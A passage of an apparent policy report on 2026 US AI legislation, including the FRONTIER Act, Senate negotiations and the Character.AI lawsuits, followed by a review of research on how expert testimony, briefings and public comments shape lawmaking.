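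This was a much better deal for supporters of regulation than the moratorium, because the freeze would expire and came with federal duties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry and labour groups.

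OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law two days before the draft appeared. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Altman met congressional leaders that week, and that the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the contents of recent state laws. The proposal clearly resembles Trahan's "federalized" laws, but this does not show that OpenAI wrote the draft. The text of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) released by Jay Obernolte's office carries a time stamp from the morning of 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, so any influence would have had to come through earlier conversations.

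### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors had released the draft to collect objections before introducing a bill. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced a revised version of the draft's provisions on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes the revisions as narrowing preemption and sharpening the rules on audits and incident reports in response to feedback. The negotiators of the spyware controls got such feedback only after agreeing on the wording.

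The office quotes about a dozen outside experts and groups, several of whom describe giving advice. They include Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits of AI companies. Most of the people quoted are policy specialists and lawyers, and a politician's office naturally selects praise for a press release. The release is good evidence that the sponsors consulted people outside the big AI companies, but it does not show how much engineers contributed or what the companies said in private.

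The bill, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size:

| Developer | Over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | The same, plus an assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

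The spending test improves on the June draft, which would not have covered a company that spent billions on research before it had much to sell. The test still would not cover a company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

Licensed verifiers would do most of the technical work. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for which tests it would use and how it would keep them up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant licences with advice from expert panels, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Under the bill, Congress would not need to know which tests work. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules through notice and comment and review the main ones every year, which would give engineers a formal chance to comment.

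Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable would be a harder problem for verifiers. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring 60 units of benefit and might cause a disaster that does 5,000 units of harm. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected harm is 50 units and the model passes, but at 2 percent it is 100 units and the model fails. A verifier would have to tell these two probabilities apart without past disasters to learn from, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can. Congress would also leave verifiers to decide how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of mass deaths, which is not an engineering question.

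The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them would help if growing budgets brought harmless models under the law, but not if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation. Such improvements in training have already undermined the European threshold.

The bill improves on California's SB 53 in how it treats incidents. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt. It would therefore probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed the same month, although its definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means.

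In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the Obernolte-Trahan measure would still override state laws on AI development for three years. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Companies would have up to a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, so an immediate freeze could leave a period when neither state nor federal rules applied.

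The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### The Senate draft and other proposals

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a different bill in private with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters, the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override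 state AI laws.

A duty of care needs less technical detail than a list of tests, because courts can decide later what a careful developer would have done. Blocking a model is harder, because an official would have to judge it before anyone outside the company had used it, and then defend that judgment in court against engineers who knew the model better. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

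Nobody had published the text by mid-September. Reuters' sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one interested party knew the terms before independent engineers could read them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations at that point. She opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing.

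Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. As with the shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill, these shutdowns could not affect copies on other people's computers.

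Many Republicans doubted that Congress should act at all. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves and warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if development paused. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said the government already had great power over the companies. Tillis, who had cast the lone vote for the moratorium, disagreed that the fear was a hoax but wanted the industry to write its own rules first. Congress could then turn some of them into law.

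*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who had already cancelled one committee vote in the summer, said any vote would have to wait until after the November elections. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a weak one on the cost of electricity for AI.

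Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. Bills the outgoing Congress does not pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. Cantwell would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which makes a weak standard with broad preemption less likely. Trump can veto a stronger one, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto without Republican votes.

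These disputes, like those in Colorado's task force, are about how far to go and who should be in charge. More study would help with some details, such as what a verifier can measure, but it would not resolve the disagreement between Cruz and Cantwell over how much power the states should keep.

### The Character.AI cases

While Congress deliberated, states passed the laws on hiring tools and advanced models described earlier, and families began to sue chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. The best-known early cases concern Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the service's characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Another family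 sued in 2025 over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023.

The lawsuits alleged that the company had designed its characters to keep children emotionally attached, had let them hold sexual conversations with minors, and had no adequate response when a child mentioned suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

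These cases partly support Dickinson's reliance on general law. The families could sue under old rules on negligence and defective products, even though no AI statute existed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but that was 21 months after Setzer's death. The settlements also left other companies without a clear ruling on what the law required.

A federal statute would probably not have prevented these two deaths unless Congress had started well before Altman's hearing. The girl in Colorado died six months after the hearing and Setzer nine months after, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Most of the proposals senators were discussing would not have addressed the problem anyway. A licensing law for the most capable models would have covered dangers such as weapons and models that copy themselves. A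 law on high-risk uses modelled on the EU's proposal would have covered hiring and credit, but for a companion chatbot it would mainly have required the company to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and Character.AI already displayed such a notice.

A narrow law on chatbots for children could have done more, and the danger was already known. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it did not check users' ages and gave children unsuitable replies. The authority acted under a general privacy law and did not need to know how the model worked. The United States had no comparable national privacy law. A law requiring age checks and a procedure for users who mentioned suicide might have reduced the risk to children who used these services in 2024 and 2025, though determined teenagers often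 get around age checks.

Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the next month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. California moved faster. Its law, in force from January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The ten-year moratorium would probably have blocked that law, because the law singles out one kind of AI, but it would not have stopped the families' lawsuits.

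### Whether restraint helped the industry

Supporters of federal restraint can point to the size of the American industry. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and less than $5 billion in Britain. Cruz has compared this to the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration mostly left the internet alone and American companies came to dominate it. On this view, a licensing law passed in 2023 would have protected OpenAI from new rivals, and many of the cheap and useful models that followed might have arrived later or not at all.

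That is plausible for licensing, which can delay every product, but less so for rules like those in the FRONTIER Act, which require nothing of most developers. The investment figures do not distinguish between the two kinds of rule. The United States already led in 2022, before ChatGPT, thanks to its cloud computing companies, venture capital and universities. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they could have had little effect on investment in 2024 except through companies' expectations. Britain had no broad AI law and still attracted a small fraction of the American total.

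The United States still had AI rules, because its states kept passing them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has regulated the largest developers since January 2026, and neither company has moved away. Both later supported a stricter law in Illinois. Congress's restraint may have spared the industry a badly designed federal licence, but it also left companies subject to the differing state laws that the moratorium's supporters had complained about.

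## What studies find about expert witnesses, comments and briefings

Congress has heard from hundreds of people about AI since 2023 but has not passed a broad law. Political scientists have studied how much difference such advice usually makes by counting witnesses, testing briefings in experiments, and checking what agencies do with written comments. Most of this research is about subjects other than AI.

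### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides the most complete record of congressional hearings. It covers 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts the 755,540 witnesses by employer. About 25 percent worked for federal agencies, 17 percent for businesses, farm groups or trade associations, and 8 percent for universities or think tanks. Researchers' share has gradually grown, but committees now hear from only about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s.

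These figures can't show how many engineers testified, because they identify witnesses by employer, and someone from Ford might design brakes or run the lobbying office. Ban and colleagues studied the testimony itself, using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. They calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list associated with analysis, adjusting for the committee and subject. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and religious groups and private citizens lowest.

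The differences were small. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, an official used about 32 more of these words than a private citizen. The method also measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, so a confident but mistaken analysis could score well, and an engineer who pointed out in plain words that a committee's definition covered every phone camera would score badly.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period, academia's share fell from 26 to 15 percent and government's from 35 to 10 percent. The report calls industry the largest group, although a mixed category that includes civil society groups was slightly larger, at 38 percent.

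The early percentages are based on few witnesses, so the trend is less exact than it looks. Only about 15 academics and 10 government witnesses testified on AI in 2025, judging by the recent percentages. Federal officials gave the most analytical testimony in Ban and colleagues' data, so Congress may be losing some of its more useful witnesses.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the technology industry dominated them, but gives conflicting totals of 21 witnesses in one passage and 16 participants, 10 of them from industry, in another. The list of names is more informative than these totals because the label "industry" covers people with different jobs. Nvidia sent its chief scientist, William Dally, while IBM sent its chief privacy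 officer and Microsoft its president.

### How committees choose witnesses

A committee's staff look for suitable witnesses and its members can suggest names, but the chair decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Committees sometimes want a range of views and sometimes want witnesses who will support a particular one.

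Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings on possible legislation with no bill attached. Committees invited larger shares of researchers, federal officials and corporations when there was no bill. Hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses, from more kinds of organisation, and larger shares came from trade associations, labour unions and membership groups.

They say this is because a chair who holds a hearing on a bill has usually already taken a position. Members then want to know who will support or oppose the bill and how voters will react. An engineer who testifies at this stage may persuade the committee to fix a detail, but is unlikely to persuade the chair that the whole approach is wrong.

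This timing is bad for technical advice. Before a bill exists, engineers can explain the technology but cannot point out a faulty definition. Industry advisers had the same problem with the spyware controls, because they saw only the general idea. Once there is a text to criticise, researchers make up a smaller share of the witnesses. Their number may not fall, because hearings on bills have more witnesses, but they compete for attention with more groups that have a stake in the result.

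Party politics also affects whom committees invite to testify. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, federal officials' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower, and researchers' share, which averaged 9.3 percent, was about 2 points higher. If that pattern holds, the Democratic House that takes over in January 2027 will invite slightly more researchers and slightly fewer of President Trump's officials. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue more generally that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what legislators hear.

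Committees that lose their own experts may also find it harder to identify outside ones. The House committees on science and on energy had relied heavily on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), requesting 55 reports between 1990 and 1995. After Congress closed OTA, researchers' share of their witnesses fell by at least 24 percent compared with other committees. Ban and colleagues think OTA's staff had helped these committees find good scientists and judge between them. The estimate is based on only two committees, and the new House majority made many other changes in 1995, including cutting committee staff. Still, it counts against the idea that Congress can easily replace its own specialists by inviting more researchers to testify.

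Ban and colleagues did not test whether any of this testimony changed a bill.

### Experiments with briefings

Briefings are easier to test than hearings because researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive them. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe what they believe was the first such experiment with the US Congress. It involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and focused on policy for children and families.

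Half of the experiment concerned the offices. Those assigned to the programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, met a trained staff member, who asked about their goals and what evidence they needed. The programme then matched them with small teams of researchers and arranged meetings. An office could ask its team for a fact sheet, a briefing or help with the wording of a bill. The comparison offices received research-based material that was already public.

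In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. The programme's offices were about 23 percent more likely than the comparison offices to introduce a bill with such language. The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce bills on these subjects, so it seems to have changed what the bills contained.

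However, the measure counted bills that called for new studies as well as bills that cited research findings, so an office could raise its score by adding a clause that ordered a report. Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether the bills passed or whether the evidence improved them.

They also surveyed the offices' staff. Those in the programme rated research 7 percent more highly as a way of understanding issues, but no more highly as a direct basis for policy or as a way of defending positions they already held. The one positive result is fairly weak evidence by itself, because three comparisons like these would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine even if the programme had no effect.

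In the same experiment, researchers who received the programme's help kept up their contact with policymakers, while those who received ordinary training reduced theirs. This matters because an adviser who gives up after one meeting won't be there when the office drafts its next bill. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an earlier pilot that improved such contact but didn't provide enough evidence that legislators used more research.

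The team that ran the programme also evaluated it, so an independent repeat would be valuable. It is also unclear how well the results apply to AI. Researchers on child policy can draw on decades of published studies, but an independent AI researcher advising a senator may never have seen the unreleased model the senator wants to regulate.

In a field experiment published in 2018, the political scientist Adam Zelizer randomly varied which members of a state legislature received briefings on particular bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor those bills, meaning that they publicly signed on as supporters. This shows that policy information can change a legislator's position, but a persuasive briefing could win cosponsors for an ill-targeted law as easily as for a good one.

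*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports another randomised trial with state legislators. The trial measured the legislators' use of research in public discourse, which is less directly related to the text of a law than bill language or cosponsorship.

Some legislators want more permanent sources of expert advice. In interviews about health policy for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, participants unanimously rated independent research agencies, such as the California Health Benefits Review Program, as the most effective and feasible way to increase the use of evidence. That program analyses proposed health insurance laws for the legislature. Participants also thought closer ties with universities would make them less reliant on lobbyists. The interviews recorded opinions about what would work,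 and politicians are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they prefer to hear from lobbyists.

### Written comments to agencies

Comments to federal agencies are public, so researchers can count the evidence each group sends. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on AI from 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. It left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals.

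They used a language model to find the sources cited in each comment. When they checked its results against documents labelled by people, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly 10. The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the business rate.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
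|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The true multiple for research articles cited by government bodies could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. Trade associations did not differ reliably from businesses in citing research, but they did cite more legal and government sources. They often speak for the same companies, which may be leaving them to cite the evidence. If so, industry as a whole supplies more evidence than the figure for businesses suggests.

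Citation counts also miss much of what company engineers can contribute, since an engineer can explain how the company's own response team fixes a software flaw without citing a journal article. A business comment with no citations might therefore contain facts that an agency could get nowhere else, or only assertions, and readers can't tell which from the count.

Tran and colleagues also assign roles to the groups, using terms from political scientist Roger Pielke. They describe businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. The data don't support this very well, because Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment asked the agency to do. A campaign group could cite forty sources that all favour the same policy, which would not widen the regulator's choices.

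The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, produced 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work. An agency that wants to guard against one-sided evidence should therefore check where each comment's sources come from, whoever sent it.

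About 42 percent of the research articles cited were preprints, which scientists publish before other experts review them. This is partly because the field moves fast, and an agency that accepted only reviewed articles would miss much of the newest research. Of the preprints that commenters cited, 44 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, though recent ones have had little time to do so.

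Tran and colleagues cannot say whether any of this evidence influenced an agency. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, and some were only requests for information.

### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues review studies of other subjects, which reach conflicting conclusions. Early research found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues later used more data and found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

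Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit while keeping their freedom to decide.

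Both findings can be true, because businesses could win most of the changes agencies make even if agencies make few. Neither kind of study fully isolates the effect of a comment. An agency may have already been planning the change it makes after receiving one. It may also leave its text alone because the comment supported the draft, or because it carefully considered an objection and found it wrong.

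The content of a comment seems to matter more than the number of people who send it. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators by Rachel Topazian and colleagues (2024), respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, although they may remember their decisions as more evidence-based than they were. Research on mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly identical letters, has found little measurable effect on final rules. These findings suggest that one engineer with a good objection could influence a rule.

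### Evidence of capture

In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described information capture as a problem of volume. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, so a company that sends a lot of technical material takes up officials' time. Groups with fewer specialists cannot check or answer it all. The company can then dominate the proceeding even if everything it sent is accurate.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture, because businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. But they compared comments of equal length, which removes much of the difference in volume that worried Wagner. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Hundreds of long submissions could overwhelm a small agency even if they cited almost no evidence.

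The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching what companies wanted is not proof of regulatory capture. Sometimes the companies are right, as they largely were about the draft spyware rule. To show capture, a study would need evidence that the companies' influence made the rule worse for the public, and very few studies have tried to measure that.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies exert influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned the management of information. The experts were mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.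 The interviews show which methods experts have noticed, but not how often companies use them or how well they work.

Leach's study of the Senate hearings gives a possible example of agenda-setting. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Leach argues that senators similarly absorbed the industry's view that nobody can stop AI from advancing.

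Some of the examples are less convincing. Leach quotes Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Senators and the industry may share some of these beliefs because both absorbed them from the wider culture.

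Companies can also influence research before anyone cites it. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. A regulator who consulted only university researchers would therefore still rely on a literature that companies had helped to shape. That influence may leave some questions unstudied, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

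Independent advice can be selective as well. Alexander Furnas and colleagues (2025) examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics, and found that only 5 percent were cited by both sides. The overlap may be small partly because most papers get few citations from anyone. Even so, a Democratic committee and a Republican one could each consult the research on AI and read almost nothing in common. A mixed panel like OTA's would at least give them some shared evidence.

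### The form of consultation with the best support

Direct and repeated contact between researchers and legislators' offices has the best support, because it is the only form of consultation tested in randomised trials among the studies covered here. The trial in Congress suggests that such contact gets more research into bills, and Zelizer's trial suggests that briefings can change which bills legislators support. Studies of hearings mostly show who gets invited. Studies of comments show that they sometimes matter and that businesses may have more than their share of influence.

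These studies measure access to advice and the use of it. They seldom measure the quality of the resulting law, and none of the ones described here tested whether consultation made a statute less likely to burden people it shouldn't or leave out people it should cover. They also rarely separate engineers from other experts. The trial in Congress involved specialists on children and families, and the studies that count witnesses and comments group people by employer.

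Written comments on a published draft may well work better than briefings for finding faulty definitions, since many engineers can examine the same words. The intrusion-software case supports this, but one case is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers could test the idea by sending a random half of several dozen draft technology bills to a panel of engineers before the committee stage, then counting how many definitions the legislature or the courts later had to correct. They would need a legislature that passed enough of the bills to compare, so a busy state like California would be a better place to try it than Congress.
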